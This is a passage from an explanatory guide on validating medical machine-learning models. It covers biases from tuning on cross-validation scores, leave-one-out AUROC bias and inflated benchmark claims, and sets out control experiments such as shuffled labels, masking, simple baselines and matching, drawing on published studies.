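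Researchers can still tune models, but problems start when they use the same cross-validation scores both to choose a model and to assess it. According to *Cross-validation pitfalls when selecting and assessing regression and classification models*, the statistician Stone was the first to distinguish clearly between these two uses.

### Choices that count as tuning

Any choice that depends on a score is tuning, even if the developer doesn't think of it as a setting. Developers of neural networks often check the validation score after every epoch and keep the best-scoring version, a practice called early stopping. A run of 100 epochs then amounts to 100 highly correlated tries. Developers also commonly tune the random seed, a number that fixes the network's starting parameters and the order of the training examples. If they train with ten seeds and report the best result, they have selected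 the luckiest run.

Choosing a threshold is also tuning, and it can inflate sensitivity and specificity. For a useless model, the two add up to 100% on average at any threshold fixed in advance. If the developer picks the best threshold on a test set of 60 ill and 60 healthy patients, the average rises to about 111%.

Data preparation steps are easy to overlook because they come before the model. In *Practical guidelines for validation of supervised machine learning models*, Wilson, Schoeman and colleagues (2025) count the length of the segments cut from a recording as a tuned setting. They compare tuning on the test set to running statistical tests until one looks significant. Their review covered 119 studies that used motion sensors to recognise animal behaviour. Of the 68 that reported on tuning, only 19 used a dedicated validation set or an inner cross-validation, although many of the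 others seem to have kept the default settings.

### Simple, holdout and nested cross-validation

Suppose the developer has 100 patients and 50 settings to compare. In simple cross-validation, they divide the patients into ten parts and predict each part with a model fitted on the other nine. They do this for all 50 settings, choose the setting with the best score and use it to refit the model on all 100 patients. They then report that best score. No model was tested on its own training patients, but the developer used the same predictions to choose the setting and to calculate the reported score.

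Holdout cross-validation avoids this by setting some patients aside at the start, say 30 of 100. The developer runs simple cross-validation on the other 70 and tests the best model once on the 30. The score is fair but rests on only 30 patients.

Nested cross-validation lets every patient serve in a fair test:

1. Divide the patients into ten outer parts and set one aside.
2. Run a complete simple cross-validation on the other 90 patients, with five inner parts and all 50 settings, and choose the winner.
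3. Refit the winner on the 90 patients and score it on the ten set aside.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for each of the other outer parts, and average the ten scores.
5. To get a model for actual use, tune once more on all 100 patients and refit.

The chosen settings may differ between rounds, so the average in step 4 applies to the whole procedure of tuning and fitting, not to one particular model. Every choice that depends on a score has to happen in step 2. A developer who dislikes the result, changes the list of settings and starts again is using the outer score for tuning.

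The main drawback of nested cross-validation is computing time. In this example, simple cross-validation takes 50 × 10 + 1 = 501 fits. Nested cross-validation takes 10 × (50 × 5 + 1) = 2,510 fits to estimate the score and another 501 to build the final model. The difference hardly matters for a logistic regression on 100 patients, which fits in a fraction of a second. But for a network that takes a day to train, 3,011 fits would take one machine more than eight years. Developers of large networks therefore usually rely on a holdout set, which works well if the set is large.

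### How much simple cross-validation inflates the score

The clearest measurements of this bias come from data with no real pattern. Varma and Simon generated at least 1,000 datasets, each with 40 samples in two equal groups and 6,000 random features. Because the features were random, any classifier should be wrong half the time on new samples. When they tuned one type of classifier by simple ten-fold cross-validation, its estimated error averaged 37.8%. In 18.5% of the datasets it was below 30%, which a reader could mistake for a promising result. For a support vector machine, a classifier that looks for the widest gap between two groups, the estimated error averaged 41.7%. Varma and Simon had repeated its feature selection in every round of cross-validation, so the bias did not come from selecting features before splitting the data.

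Demircioğlu (2026), in *Measuring the optimistic bias of cross-validation in radiomics*, measured the effect in real patient data. Radiomics turns a CT, MRI or PET scan into hundreds or thousands of numerical features, such as a tumour's shape and texture, and feeds them to a classifier. The study used 32 public datasets with 114 to 969 patients each, usually with more features than patients. Demircioğlu tuned the model on half of each dataset, trying at least 72 combinations of feature-selection method, number of features and classifier, then tested the finished model on the other half. The study repeated this ten times per dataset, with a new random split each time.

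| Procedure | Estimated AUROC | AUROC on unseen half |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Simple, ten parts | 0.763 | 0.662 |
| Simple, ten parts, repeated five times | 0.744 | 0.668 |
| Holdout | 0.648 | 0.653 |
| Nested, model refitted at the end | 0.667 | 0.662 |
| Nested, average of the ten outer models | 0.667 | 0.680 |

Simple cross-validation overestimated the AUROC by 0.10. It overestimated the Matthews correlation by more, giving 0.456 when the true value was 0.250. Repeating the cross-validation with new random splits makes each setting's score less noisy, so chance has less influence on which setting is chosen. But most of the inflation remained because the patients were still the same.

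The refitted models from simple and nested cross-validation did equally well on unseen patients, since both come from the same kind of search. Only the performance estimate from simple cross-validation was wrong. Demircioğlu recommends using nested cross-validation and averaging the predictions of the models from the outer rounds instead of refitting a single model. Averaging gave the best results on the unseen half, probably because the models had different settings and made different mistakes.

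Holdout testing was about as unbiased, but its results varied more. In the smallest datasets, the holdout set contained about 17 patients. Both halves of each dataset came from the same source, so even an AUROC of 0.66 may overestimate performance at another hospital. Nested cross-validation has the same limitation unless its outer folds keep hospitals separate.

### When the difference is negligible

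Developers who want to avoid the extra computing that nested cross-validation requires can cite Wainer and Cawley (2018), *Nested cross-validation when selecting classifiers is overzealous for most practical applications*. They compared 12 classification algorithms on 115 datasets, nearly all with more cases than features. Simple and nested cross-validation picked the same algorithm 62% of the time, against 8% for random choices. When the two methods picked different algorithms, the algorithms' accuracy on new data differed by less than the ordinary error in estimating it.

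The title of Wainer and Cawley's paper suggests a broader conclusion than their study supports. They asked whether simple cross-validation selects a good algorithm, and they state that its score is biased upwards. Their finding therefore agrees with the radiomics results, in which simple cross-validation selected good models but overestimated their performance.

On their kind of data, though, even the score is nearly right. Demircioğlu reran the radiomics experiment on 110 of their datasets and found that simple cross-validation overestimated the AUROC by only 0.008, probably because the scores varied little by chance. The average AUROC was 0.89, compared with about 0.66 in radiomics, and strong signals and large samples both reduce the standard error. With 250 ill and 250 healthy patients and a true AUROC of 0.89, the standard error is about 0.015. The best score among 50 equally good settings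 would then be about 0.03 too high if the scores were independent, and 0.01 too high if their correlation were 0.9.

The score can be inflated even with few features. Demircioğlu cites simulations by Subramanian and Simon in which this happened, especially when the features predicted the outcome weakly. In the radiomics data, the inflation depended on the number of patients but had no clear relation to the number of features.

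The number of hyperparameters also matters. Wainer and Cawley's algorithms had at most three. They describe an earlier experiment in which Cawley and Talbot gave a support vector machine a separate hyperparameter for every feature. This version looked better than the ordinary one under simple cross-validation, but under nested cross-validation the ordinary one was significantly better on 7 of 13 datasets and significantly worse on one. Simple cross-validation is reasonable for a developer with thousands of patients, a strong signal and two or three hyperparameters, but not for one with 150 patients and a long list of hyperparameters.

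### Leaving out one patient at a time

When Varma and Simon applied nested cross-validation to random data, the estimated error was 54.2%, worse than guessing. Their outer loop, which left out one sample at a time, is a more likely cause than the one they gave. They attributed the error to training on 39 samples instead of 40, but an extra sample of pure noise can't help a classifier.

Researchers with very few patients often use leave-one-out cross-validation because it keeps nearly everyone in the training set. Each round tests only one patient, but an AUROC needs at least one ill and one healthy patient, so they pool the predictions from all the rounds and calculate a single AUROC. In *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation*, Austin, Pe'er and Korem (2025) prove that leaving one patient out at a time creates a link between each patient's label and the data used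 to train the model tested on that patient.

Let N be the number of patients, μ the share who are ill, and y the label of the patient left out, 1 for ill and 0 for healthy. The share of ill patients in the training set is then

(Nμ − y) / (N − 1).

In leave-one-out cross-validation with N patients, the share of ill patients in the training data is lower by 1/(N − 1) when the patient left out is ill than when the patient left out is healthy. Geroldinger, Lusa and colleagues (2023), in *Leave-one-out cross-validation, penalization, and differential bias of some prediction model performance measures*, give an example with 20 patients, of whom 5 have the outcome. If an ill patient is left out, 4 of the remaining 19 are ill (21%). If a healthy one is left out, 5 of the 19 are ill (26%). A model that learns nothing useful from the features will predict roughly the training average for each patient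 left out. It therefore gives every ill patient a lower risk than every healthy one, and its AUROC is 0 instead of 0.5.

Even a tiny shift can have this effect, because AUROC depends only on the order of the predictions. Austin and colleagues simulated random datasets of 250 or more patients, where the shift is at most 0.4 percentage points. Logistic regression still had an average AUROC of 0.23. Random forests were barely affected (0.48), because their predictions are further from the training average.

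Tuning on such a score pushes the developer towards the wrong settings. Regularisation is a penalty on large weights that keeps a model from fitting noise, and it also pulls the predictions towards the training average. On random data every strength of regularisation is equally useless, but in leave-one-out testing the strongest settings had an AUROC of 0 and the weakest had 0.48, so a developer who trusted those numbers would choose the weakest. When Austin and colleagues predicted complications of immunotherapy using real data on melanoma patients, leave-one-out testing also favoured much weaker regularisation than their corrected method did. Nested cross-validation doesn't help if the outer loop still leaves out one patient at a time.

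Their remedy is to remove one more patient from each training set, chosen at random from those with the opposite label to the patient left out. In the example with 20 patients, each training set then has 18 patients, 4 of them ill, whichever patient is left out. The training average no longer carries information about the label, and the average AUROC on random data returns to 0.5.

The correction usually makes a small difference on real data, and raised the AUROC by between 0.005 and 0.021 across four published analyses. The effect is larger when the signal is weak or the regularisation is strong. For outcomes measured on a scale, such as blood pressure, the method can only choose a patient whose removal brings the average close to where it should be, so some bias remains.

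Parker, Günter and Bedo (2007), in *Stratification bias in low signal microarray studies*, had already described this bias and proposed the same remedy of removing a training case to balance each round. They showed that the bias can also affect larger test parts if the share of ill patients varies between them and the developer pools the predictions. Calculating the AUROC separately in each part and averaging the results avoids the bias, because predictions from different models are never compared. Geroldinger and colleagues recommend either five-fold cross-validation with many repetitions, or leaving out one ill and one healthy patient together and counting how often the model ranks the pair correctly. With 50 ill patients among 100, the pairwise method requires 2,500 fits, compared with 100 when leaving out one patient at a time.

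In Geroldinger and colleagues' simulations, leave-one-out AUROC was most biased for ridge regression, a form of regularised regression, with estimates up to 0.274 too low. *Perfusion Pressure Deficits as Early Indicators of Abdominal Compartment Syndrome* (2026), a study of newborns who had surgery for a hernia of the diaphragm, still reports this measure for a ridge regression, although only two of the babies had the complication. Leaving out either of them halves the share of affected babies in the training data.

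### When many groups share a test set

Luck can inflate the best published score on a dataset even if no developer has tuned on the test set. Suppose 50 research groups download the same public dataset, and each tests one model on its test set, once. Anyone who cites the best published result has picked the best of 50, like the developer at the start of this section. If other groups then copy the winning design, adjust it and test it on the same patients, the test set gradually becomes a validation set for the whole field.

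Organisers of a public test set can slow this down by keeping the labels secret and limiting how often each group may submit predictions, but only testing on new patients solves the problem. Until someone has done that with the leading model, its score is best read as an optimistic estimate.

### Equal scores, different models

Tuning also relies on scores to identify better models, but models with equal scores often aren't interchangeable, as D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) show in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source.

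To test for this, they trained the same system repeatedly on the same data, changing only arbitrary details such as the random seed. They compared the models on stress tests, which check behaviour that matters in practice but is not covered by an ordinary test set. A stress test may score groups of patients separately, use images from a different instrument, or alter an input in a way that should not affect the answer. In every application they studied, including medical imaging and predictions from health records, models with equivalent held-out scores differed on the stress tests.

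This failure differs from the one in the two-hospital example, where the marker improved the held-out score. Every retrained model there would tend to rely on the marker and fail in much the same way at a third hospital. If genuine signs and an artefact predict the label equally well, the score favours neither, and the seed can determine which one the model uses. Large differences between seeds on a stress test therefore suggest underspecification, while a similar drop across all seeds suggests a problem with the data.

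A developer can train the model with the chosen settings on several random seeds and report the range of results on each stress test. The seed with the highest validation AUROC won't reliably be the one that works best elsewhere. Choosing the seed that does best on the stress test is more sensible, but it turns the stress test into tuning data, so the final score has to come from other patients. D'Amour and colleagues' results suggest that a model can do better on such tests without its ordinary score falling.

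### Claims to beat the competition

*False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?* (Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues, 2025) examined 347 papers from the 2023 meeting of MICCAI, a leading conference on medical image analysis. The papers covered classification, such as deciding whether a scan shows a tumour, and segmentation, which means outlining the tumour or organ. More than 80% claimed that their method outperformed others. The median gain over the runner-up was 0.01, measured as accuracy for classification and as overlap with the correct outline for segmentation.

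From each paper's gain and test-set size, the researchers estimated the probability that the new method was in fact no better than the runner-up.

| | Classification | Segmentation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Papers | 126 | 221 |
| Median test set | 500 images | 62 images |
| Papers that tested for statistical significance | 13% | 10% |
| Probability of a false claim above 5% | 86% of papers | 53% |
| Probability of a false claim above 30% | 58% of papers | 25% |

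A typical classification result shows why the numbers are so high. On 500 images, a gain of 0.01 in accuracy means five more correct classifications. Suppose the two models disagree on 45 images, with the new one right on 25 and the old one on 20. Two equally good models could easily produce a split at least that favourable to the new one, and the probability that the new model is no better is about 23%. With 4,000 images and the same proportions, the split would be 200 to 160 and the probability about 2%. Christodoulou and colleagues likewise conclude that confirming a gain of 0.01 takes a test set at least eight times the usual size. Segmentation papers did better with fewer images because each outline gets a graded score based on many pixels, while a classification is only right or wrong.

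The calculation depends on how often two models are right on the same images, which papers rarely report. The researchers estimated this from other datasets, and their conclusion held when they assumed more or less agreement. A high probability also doesn't prove that a particular claim is false. But the estimates account only for chance variation in the test images. They assume the published scores aren't inflated, and Christodoulou and colleagues name repeated testing on the same test set as one practice that inflates such scores.

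Unequal tuning can create a gap between two methods that would persist even on a huge test set. If developers try 50 settings of their own method and run the older one with its defaults, their method may score higher because of the extra tuning, even if its design is no better. If the scores also come from the data used for tuning, the new method's score is further inflated by luck, because it is the best of 50 results. In the example at the start of this section, two equally good methods would then appear to differ by 0.11.

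Even a small difference in the number of hyperparameters may change how algorithms rank. In Wainer and Cawley's comparison of 12 algorithms, gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees, ranked first under simple cross-validation but third under nested cross-validation. It had one more hyperparameter than its two closest rivals, and Wainer and Cawley suspect that this explains its higher rank under simple cross-validation. They warn against using simple cross-validation as evidence that one algorithm beats another.

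A fair comparison gives every method, including any simple clinical model, the same number of tuning trials on the same splits. It then compares the tuned models' predictions patient by patient on a test set not used to train or tune any of them. Papers that claim a gain of 0.01 should state how many settings were tried for each method, because otherwise readers can't tell whether the gain came from a better design or a longer search.

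## Running control experiments

Even a carefully tuned and fairly tested model can get its score by relying on a hospital marker or the patients' ages. Laboratory scientists guard against this kind of mistake with controls, which are extra runs of an experiment whose outcome they can predict. Developers can do the same with a medical model, usually with little extra work, because most controls reuse the patient data and code they already have.

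Some control experiments are negative controls, tests that a sound model should fail, so passing one reveals an artefact. Others test whether the model outperforms a much simpler method, or whether it still performs well without a difference between ill and healthy patients that it may have exploited.

### Knee X-rays and beer

In 2024, Hill, Koback and Schilling trained ResNet18 networks, a simple standard type, to predict from knee X-rays whether people avoided beer and whether they avoided refried beans. Neither habit should be visible in a knee. The X-rays came from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a study funded by the US National Institutes of Health, and numbered more than 25,000, according to Popular Science's *AI thought knee X-rays could tell if you drink beer*. The networks reached an AUROC of 0.63 for beans and 0.73 for beer, according to Health Imaging's *How AI 'cheating' could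 impact algorithm reliability*.

Dartmouth Health, the researchers' own institution, described such results as "highly accurate" in *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer*, as did Popular Science. That overstates the results, since guessing would score 0.5. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* more fairly calls the accuracy for beans "moderate".

Hill and colleagues traced the predictions to confounders such as the X-ray machine and the clinic. Removing these confounders helped only marginally, because the networks picked up other patterns instead. The networks could even learn to tell what year an X-ray was taken. The researchers point out that a network's ability to recognise such variables doesn't show that it will use them in another task.

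Few targets are strictly impossible to predict. Knees differ with age, sex and body weight, and drinking habits very probably do too. Some of the AUROC for beer may therefore come from real anatomy, in which case that part of the prediction would be confounded but not based on the equipment.

The choice of target determines what the control can detect. In the two-hospital example, suppose 40% of the patients at A and 5% of those at B live near the sea. A network that recognises the metal marker would predict this with an AUROC of 0.75, the same as its score for pneumonia, and the developer would know that something was wrong. If the target had instead been whether patients were born on an odd day of the month, the AUROC would have been 0.5, because odd birthdays are equally common at both hospitals, and the developer would not have noticed the marker.

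So a score near 0.5 is reassuring only if the nonsense target varies between hospitals, machines and years about as much as the disease does. A higher score is a warning about the dataset and a rough benchmark for other models trained on it. If a network predicts future knee pain from the same X-rays with an AUROC of 0.70, it has done no better than the network that predicted beer drinking, and its score alone is not evidence of a new sign in the joint.

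### Shuffled labels

A developer can also break the link between patients and labels by shuffling the real labels at random, then rerunning the entire analysis. They repeat both steps perhaps 100 times, and the average AUROC should be 0.5. A single run isn't enough, because with 60 ill and 60 healthy test patients, a shuffled run will occasionally reach 0.60 by chance.

An average well above 0.5 means that the procedure produces good scores even when there is nothing to learn. Oversampling before the split and using data from all the patients to choose measurements both did this with random data. Picking the best of 50 settings on 120 validation patients would give about 0.61 if the errors were independent. An average well below 0.5 also indicates a fault, and leave-one-out testing can cause it.

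The developer has to shuffle the labels before any step that uses them, and has to give all of a patient's data the same new label. For example, the recordings of pregnant women were each cut into ten segments. If all ten segments of a recording get the same new label, a model that recognises individual women will still score well, which reveals the leak. If each segment gets its own random label, recognising the woman no longer helps, so the AUROC falls to 0.5 and the developer misses the leak.

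A model can pass this test and still rely on shortcuts. In the two-hospital example, shuffling all 2,000 labels breaks the link between hospital and pneumonia, so the useless model drops to 0.5 and passes. The test also doesn't detect answers that are already in the data, such as a drug prescribed after the diagnosis or the corrected microbe counts that identified 32 cancers.

Shuffling the labels within each hospital is more informative. Hospital A still has 400 pneumonia labels and hospital B still has 50, but they are now assigned to random patients. A network trained on these labels can learn only how common pneumonia is at each hospital, and it scores 0.75. If the network trained on the real labels also scores 0.75, there is no evidence that it uses the lungs. If it scores 0.85, it has also learned something that varies between patients at the same hospital, though this could still be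 their age or the imaging machine.

### Images without the lungs

A developer can test an image model by covering the part of the picture where the disease should be. Maguolo and colleagues did this with COVID-19 X-rays, as described earlier. *Mask of Truth* (Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues, 2025) did it more systematically with 93,203 chest X-rays from the PadChest collection. The researchers trained some networks on the full images and others on images with either the lungs or everything except the lungs blacked out. They made each type of mask in two shapes, one following the outline of the lungs and the other a rectangle around them. The rectangle matters because a lung-shaped black patch still shows the size of the lungs and the edge of the heart.

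The networks still detected all five findings when trained and tested on images with the whole rectangle blacked out. The lowest AUROC was 0.74, for pneumonia. For fluid around the lungs, the AUROC was between 0.85 and 0.93 on every version of the images. Networks trained on full images did better when tested on images without lungs than on images showing only the lungs, where they performed near or below chance for three of the findings.

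Chance is too low a baseline because year of birth, sex and the direction of the X-ray partly predict a patient's health. Sourget and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to those three facts alone, which reached 0.60 for pneumonia and 0.72 for fluid. The networks scored higher than this on images without lungs, so they were using other information as well. A radiology resident also read a sample of the images. In those without lungs, the resident found 2 of 35 abnormalities, one of them an enlarged heart that the mask had left visible. This was one reader and a small sample, but the result makes it unlikely that ordinary signs of disease outside the mask explain the networks' scores.

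A model that relies on real signs of disease could still score above chance with the lungs masked out, because fluid around the lungs lies partly outside the mask and an enlarged heart remains visible. Low scores on images of the lungs alone are also ambiguous, because a network trained on full images was not trained on isolated organs against a black background.

Results on another dataset, ChestX-ray14, point to something specific to PadChest. The networks trained without lungs scored between 0.51 and 0.63 on ChestX-ray14, and those trained on full images scored between 0.56 and 0.72. But this test used full images for all the networks. Those trained without lungs had not seen such images in training, which may explain part of their poor scores.

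The second half of the study shows how a model can pass a control experiment and still be wrong. Doctors diagnose glaucoma, a disease of the optic nerve, partly by examining the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye. Sourget and colleagues trained neural networks on 1,345 photographs of the retina.

| What the network saw | AUROC for glaucoma |
| --- | --- |
| Whole photograph | 0.68 |
| Optic disc only | 0.78 |
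| Rectangle around the disc only | 0.64 |
| Everything except the disc | 0.58 |
| Everything except the rectangle | 0.44 |

This is roughly the pattern to hope for, because little of the performance remains once the disc is removed. The researchers then changed the size of the masks for only one of the two groups, healthy or glaucoma. The smallest enlargement they tried raised the AUROC of the disc-only network to 1.0, because the network was responding to the size of the visible patch. The relevant sign of glaucoma is the proportion of the disc taken up by the hollow at its centre, not the size of the disc itself. Disc size also varies between populations, so a network that depends on it could misjudge whole groups of patients.

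Masking detects only shortcuts that lie outside the masked region. If the score barely falls after masking, the developer still has to find out what the model is using. Testers can run the same control on models that answer questions about medical images by leaving out the image.

### Tumour grade as a rival

The logistic regression in *Mask of Truth* is an example of a simple baseline, a predictor that a complex model should beat. In cancer pathology, tumour grade is an obvious baseline. Pathologists already grade most tumours by how abnormal the tissue looks under the microscope. Many research groups train networks to infer biomarkers, such as gene mutations, from images of the same stained tissue, hoping to replace slower and more expensive molecular tests.

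*Confounding factors and biases abound when predicting molecular biomarkers from histological images* (Dawood, Branson and colleagues, 2026) examined such networks in 8,221 patients with breast, colorectal, lung or endometrial cancer. The University of Warwick's *AI cancer tools risk “shortcut learning” rather than detecting true biology* reports that the networks scored just over 80% on certain tasks, against about 75% for the grade alone. These "accuracy scores" are probably AUROCs, the measure the researchers chose. Either way, the grade already in the patient's file was enough to achieve most of the networks' performance on those tasks.

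Two predictors can have similar scores but use different information. To test whether the networks depended on grade, the researchers scored tumours of the same grade separately. Nature Biomedical Engineering's *Peer Review File* (2026) reports several of these comparisons, all using a logistic regression on features from TITAN, a large network pretrained on 330,000 tissue slides.

| Biomarker and patients | All grades | Within a grade |
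| --- | --- | --- |
| TP53 mutation, breast cancer | 0.84 | about 0.73 |
| Oestrogen receptor, breast cancer, White patients | 0.85 | 0.66 (grade 1) |
| TP53 mutation, endometrial cancer | 0.83 | 0.77 (high grade) |
| TP53 mutation, endometrial cancer, outside patients | 0.61 | 0.53 (high grade) |

The breast cancer comparisons used models trained separately within each grade. These models had fewer patients to learn from, which would lower their scores somewhat even without a shortcut. An analysis restricted to White patients showed that differences between racial groups did not explain the drops in score.

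In the endometrial data, TP53 mutations were more common in high-grade tumours in the training archive but less common in them in the outside patients. One model scored 0.70 on high-grade tumours from the archive but 0.36 on those from outside, which means it ranked nearly two pairs in three the wrong way round. Dawood and colleagues attribute the drop to the changed link between mutation and grade. That can't be the whole explanation, because every tumour in this comparison was high-grade, although some may have looked more typical of a high grade than others.

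Other biomarkers can act as shortcuts in the same way. Many colorectal tumours with a mutation in the BRAF gene also have microsatellite instability (MSI), a fault in DNA repair that changes how the tissue looks. A network can then predict BRAF by recognising MSI. Dawood and colleagues found that scores for predicting either marker fell substantially among patients who had the same status for the other. They also used permutation tests, a form of shuffling, to check for this kind of dependence. Howard and colleagues found that both markers could still be predicted when the data were split by hospital. Such a split removes the shortcut through site signatures in tissue images, but not a shortcut that exists in the tumours themselves, which may also be present in outside patients.

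A model that confuses MSI with a BRAF mutation could have a high AUROC and still lead doctors to choose the wrong drug. Immunotherapy often works against tumours with MSI, while doctors treat BRAF-mutated tumours with drugs that block the mutated protein's signalling.

### A confounder or part of the disease?

Gustav, van Treeck and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing genotype–phenotype correlations in colorectal cancer with deep learning*, found a similar pattern but interpreted it more favourably. They trained one network on 731 patients to predict many biomarkers at once, then tested it on 645 patients from other cohorts. The AUROC was 0.93 for MSI, 0.86 for mutations in the gene RNF43 and 0.78 for those in BRAF. The best-predicted mutations were largely those that tend to occur together with MSI. The AUROC was only 0.65 for KRAS mutations, which do not tend to occur with MSI.

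When the researchers divided the patients by MSI status, they found the errors expected if the network was using MSI as a shortcut. It tended to give high BRAF scores to tumours with MSI but no BRAF mutation, and low scores to tumours with the mutation but no MSI. Among patients without MSI, AUROCs of 0.60 to 0.70 were only weak evidence of a signal specific to each mutation, and for some genes this evidence came from very few cases. Only 39 of these patients had a BRAF mutation, and three had a BMPR2 mutation.

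Removing MSI from the prediction targets barely changed the results. In one cohort, the AUROC for BRAF fell from 0.83 to 0.82. This is unsurprising, because the tissue still looked the same and the model could learn to use its appearance from the BRAF labels alone.

Gustav and colleagues call that appearance an integrated phenotype rather than a confounder. They argue that MSI and the mutations that accompany it belong to one biological process, and that the tissue shows their combined effect. This is a reasonable description of the biology, but a patient whose tumour has MSI and no BRAF mutation gets the same false alarm under either name. The two teams disagree mostly about the term, since both recommend scoring the subgroups separately.

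The two groups also broadly agree on how the tools could be used. Gustav and colleagues suggest cheap pre-screening, especially where money for sequencing is short. Dawood and colleagues accept using the tools for triage if a molecular test confirms the result. They also see uses in drug development, in generating hypotheses, and in studying old tissue collections where further tests are impossible. They do not consider current models a substitute for molecular testing. One of their reviewers asked why an oncologist would accept a model that predicts oestrogen receptor status with 90% accuracy when a standard stain measures the receptor directly.

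If a model performs no better than the grade, it has not been shown to add anything, though it may still save work if it does the grading automatically. Beating the grade alone does not show that a model improves on the other facts a doctor would readily have, so the comparison needs to include those too. Both methods need to be tested on the same patients.

### When addition beats deep learning

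The simple model used for comparison can sometimes be very simple. Biologists switch genes on or off in cells and measure how the activity of thousands of other genes changes. There are far too many combinations of genes to test, so developers have built large neural networks, some pretrained on data from millions of cells, to predict the results of experiments nobody has run.

Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, compared seven such models with rules that contain hardly any biology. One set of experiments had activated 100 genes singly and 124 pairs of genes. The models could learn from all the single genes and half the pairs, and had to predict the other half. The simplest rule predicted no change at all. The additive rule was

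prediction for A and B together = result for A + result for B − result for untreated cells,

with activity on a logarithmic scale. If activating A raises another gene by 1.0 and activating B raises it by 0.5, the rule predicts a rise of 1.5.

All seven models had substantially larger errors than the additive rule, which used no data on gene pairs. The additive rule cannot predict when two genes together will have an unexpected effect, but none of the models identified those cases better than a rule that predicts no change. For single genes whose activation or silencing was not in the training data, none of the models consistently beat a linear model or the average of all the training experiments.

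The researchers asked the models' developers to check the code, so careless use of the models is a less likely explanation. The study used only four datasets, all from cancer cell lines. *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness* (Wong, Hill and Moccia, 2025) also reported a simple baseline that outperformed the best deep models.

Miller and colleagues replied later in 2025 with a preprint that reached the opposite conclusion, *Deep Learning-Based Genetic Perturbation Models Do Outperform Uninformative Baselines on Well-Calibrated Metrics*. They argue that the poor results came largely from the metrics the benchmarks used. Their argument has some merit, because disturbing almost any gene may change a cell in some of the same ways. A prediction of the average response can therefore correlate well with every experiment while containing no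 information specific to any gene. *Diversity by Design* (2025) also warns against metrics that reward such averages.

Workshop slides from EMBL (2025), where Huber works, set out two remedies. *Systema*, an evaluation framework, scores each prediction relative to the other perturbations, so that models get no credit for predicting the shared response. Miller and colleagues want measures that clearly separate a positive control from a negative one, because a score that hardly distinguishes a good prediction from an uninformative one cannot rank the models in between. However, better scoring does not always favour the models, since *Systema* found that simple averages performed comparably to three established methods across ten datasets.

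The newest results are mixed. In *The Delta Gap* (2026), a trivial linear baseline beat every deep model tested on one widely used dataset. *OCCAM* (2026) presents a new model that leads the other trained models in 8 of 12 comparisons, but leads in only 5 when simple baselines are included. The new model was the best of all the methods at telling perturbations apart. On one cell line, however, the deep models' errors in predicting the level of gene activity were 10 to 15 times those of a baseline that repeated the average of the untreated cells. The review *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data* considers the question still open and advises choosing a measure that suits the intended use of the predictions. This advice also applies to clinical models, where a baseline can look weak or strong depending on the measure.

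### Listening for COVID-19

During the pandemic, many groups trained models to recognise COVID-19 from the sound of a cough or a voice. By July 2022, 93 papers had reported evidence that this could work, 44 of them with scores above 0.90. *Audio-based AI classifiers show no evidence of improved COVID-19 screening* (Coppock, Nicholson and colleagues, 2022) tested the idea on recordings from 67,842 people in England, 23,514 of whom had a positive PCR test. The volunteers coughed, breathed out sharply and read a sentence aloud.

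Most participants came from the national testing service, which people generally used because they felt ill, so symptoms were a far better clue to infection among them than in the general population. The correlation between having symptoms and having COVID-19 was 0.66 among people recruited this way, compared with 0.15 in a random sample of a population in which 2% are infected. A network could therefore do well by detecting audible cold symptoms.

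Matching can remedy this problem. The researchers sorted people into narrow groups with the same sex, ten-year age band, recruitment route and answers to six questions about symptoms and asthma. Within each group, they kept equal numbers of infected and uninfected people, so that none of the matched characteristics could predict infection. From a group with 80 infected and 20 uninfected people, for example, they could keep 20 of each. In the two-hospital example, matching patients by hospital would leave 400 with pneumonia and 400 without it from A, and 50 of each from B. The marker's AUROC would fall from 0.75 to 0.50.

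| Training data | Test data | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random split | Random split | 0.846 |
| Unmatched | Matched | 0.619 |
| Unmatched | Matched, later recruits | 0.621 |
| Matched | Matched | 0.635 |
| Matched | Matched, later recruits | 0.604 |

The researchers had fixed the analysis plan and the data splits in advance, so they could not choose a comparison because its result was favourable. Training the networks on matched people hardly helped. If easier clues had masked a strong sign of COVID-19 in the recordings, the networks should have had a better chance of finding it in the matched data, although that training set was much smaller, with 2,599 infected people.

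Even 0.62 may overstate the method's performance, because matching can account only for factors that were measured. Infected people may have recorded themselves in different rooms or had symptoms that the survey missed. As a rough check, the researchers replaced each infected person's recording with the most similar one from an uninfected person, which should remove any sound peculiar to the infection. The AUROC of a simpler classifier fell from 0.60 to 0.55, still above the chance level of 0.50. The researchers take this as a hint that unmeasured differences contributed, but say the evidence is inconclusive.

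Matching can also remove too much. COVID-19 causes coughs, so a network that detects a cough is detecting a real effect of the disease. The recordings can still contain useful information about infection, but the low matched score means that they add little to what a person could report on a symptom questionnaire.

Coppock and colleagues compared a network that used only sound with a model that used only questionnaire answers about symptoms and personal details such as age and sex. They assembled a test set to resemble the general population, with symptoms in 65% of infected people and 20% of the others. The questionnaire model had an AUROC of 0.757, the sound network had 0.733, and combining them gave 0.787. On another team's data the gap was wider, with 0.81 for the questionnaire model and 0.68 for the same type of network.

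The gain from 0.757 to 0.787 was far too large to be chance, but that does not settle whether recording people is worthwhile. To judge this, the researchers calculated the average benefit of each test. In their simplest case it is

benefit = π × (R − ε) × sensitivity − (1 − π) × ε × (1 − specificity),

where π is the share of people infected, R is the number of infections prevented by isolating one infected person, and ε is the harm of isolating anyone, measured in infections. Take a test with a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 80%, when 2% of people are infected and R is 1. If ε is 0.02, a thousand tests do as much good as preventing about eight infections. If ε is 0.2, they do more harm than good. Over the range of values that the researchers tried, adding sound to the questionnaire was sometimes better and sometimes worse than the questionnaire alone.

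If a model's score remains high after matching, the matched characteristics cannot be the reason, while a fall like this one shows that they supplied much of the original performance. Matching also leaves a much smaller group of people to test on, 1,814 in Coppock and colleagues' study. They advise planning for matching at recruitment, when researchers can still look for uninfected people with a cough.

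## Finding out which features a trained model uses

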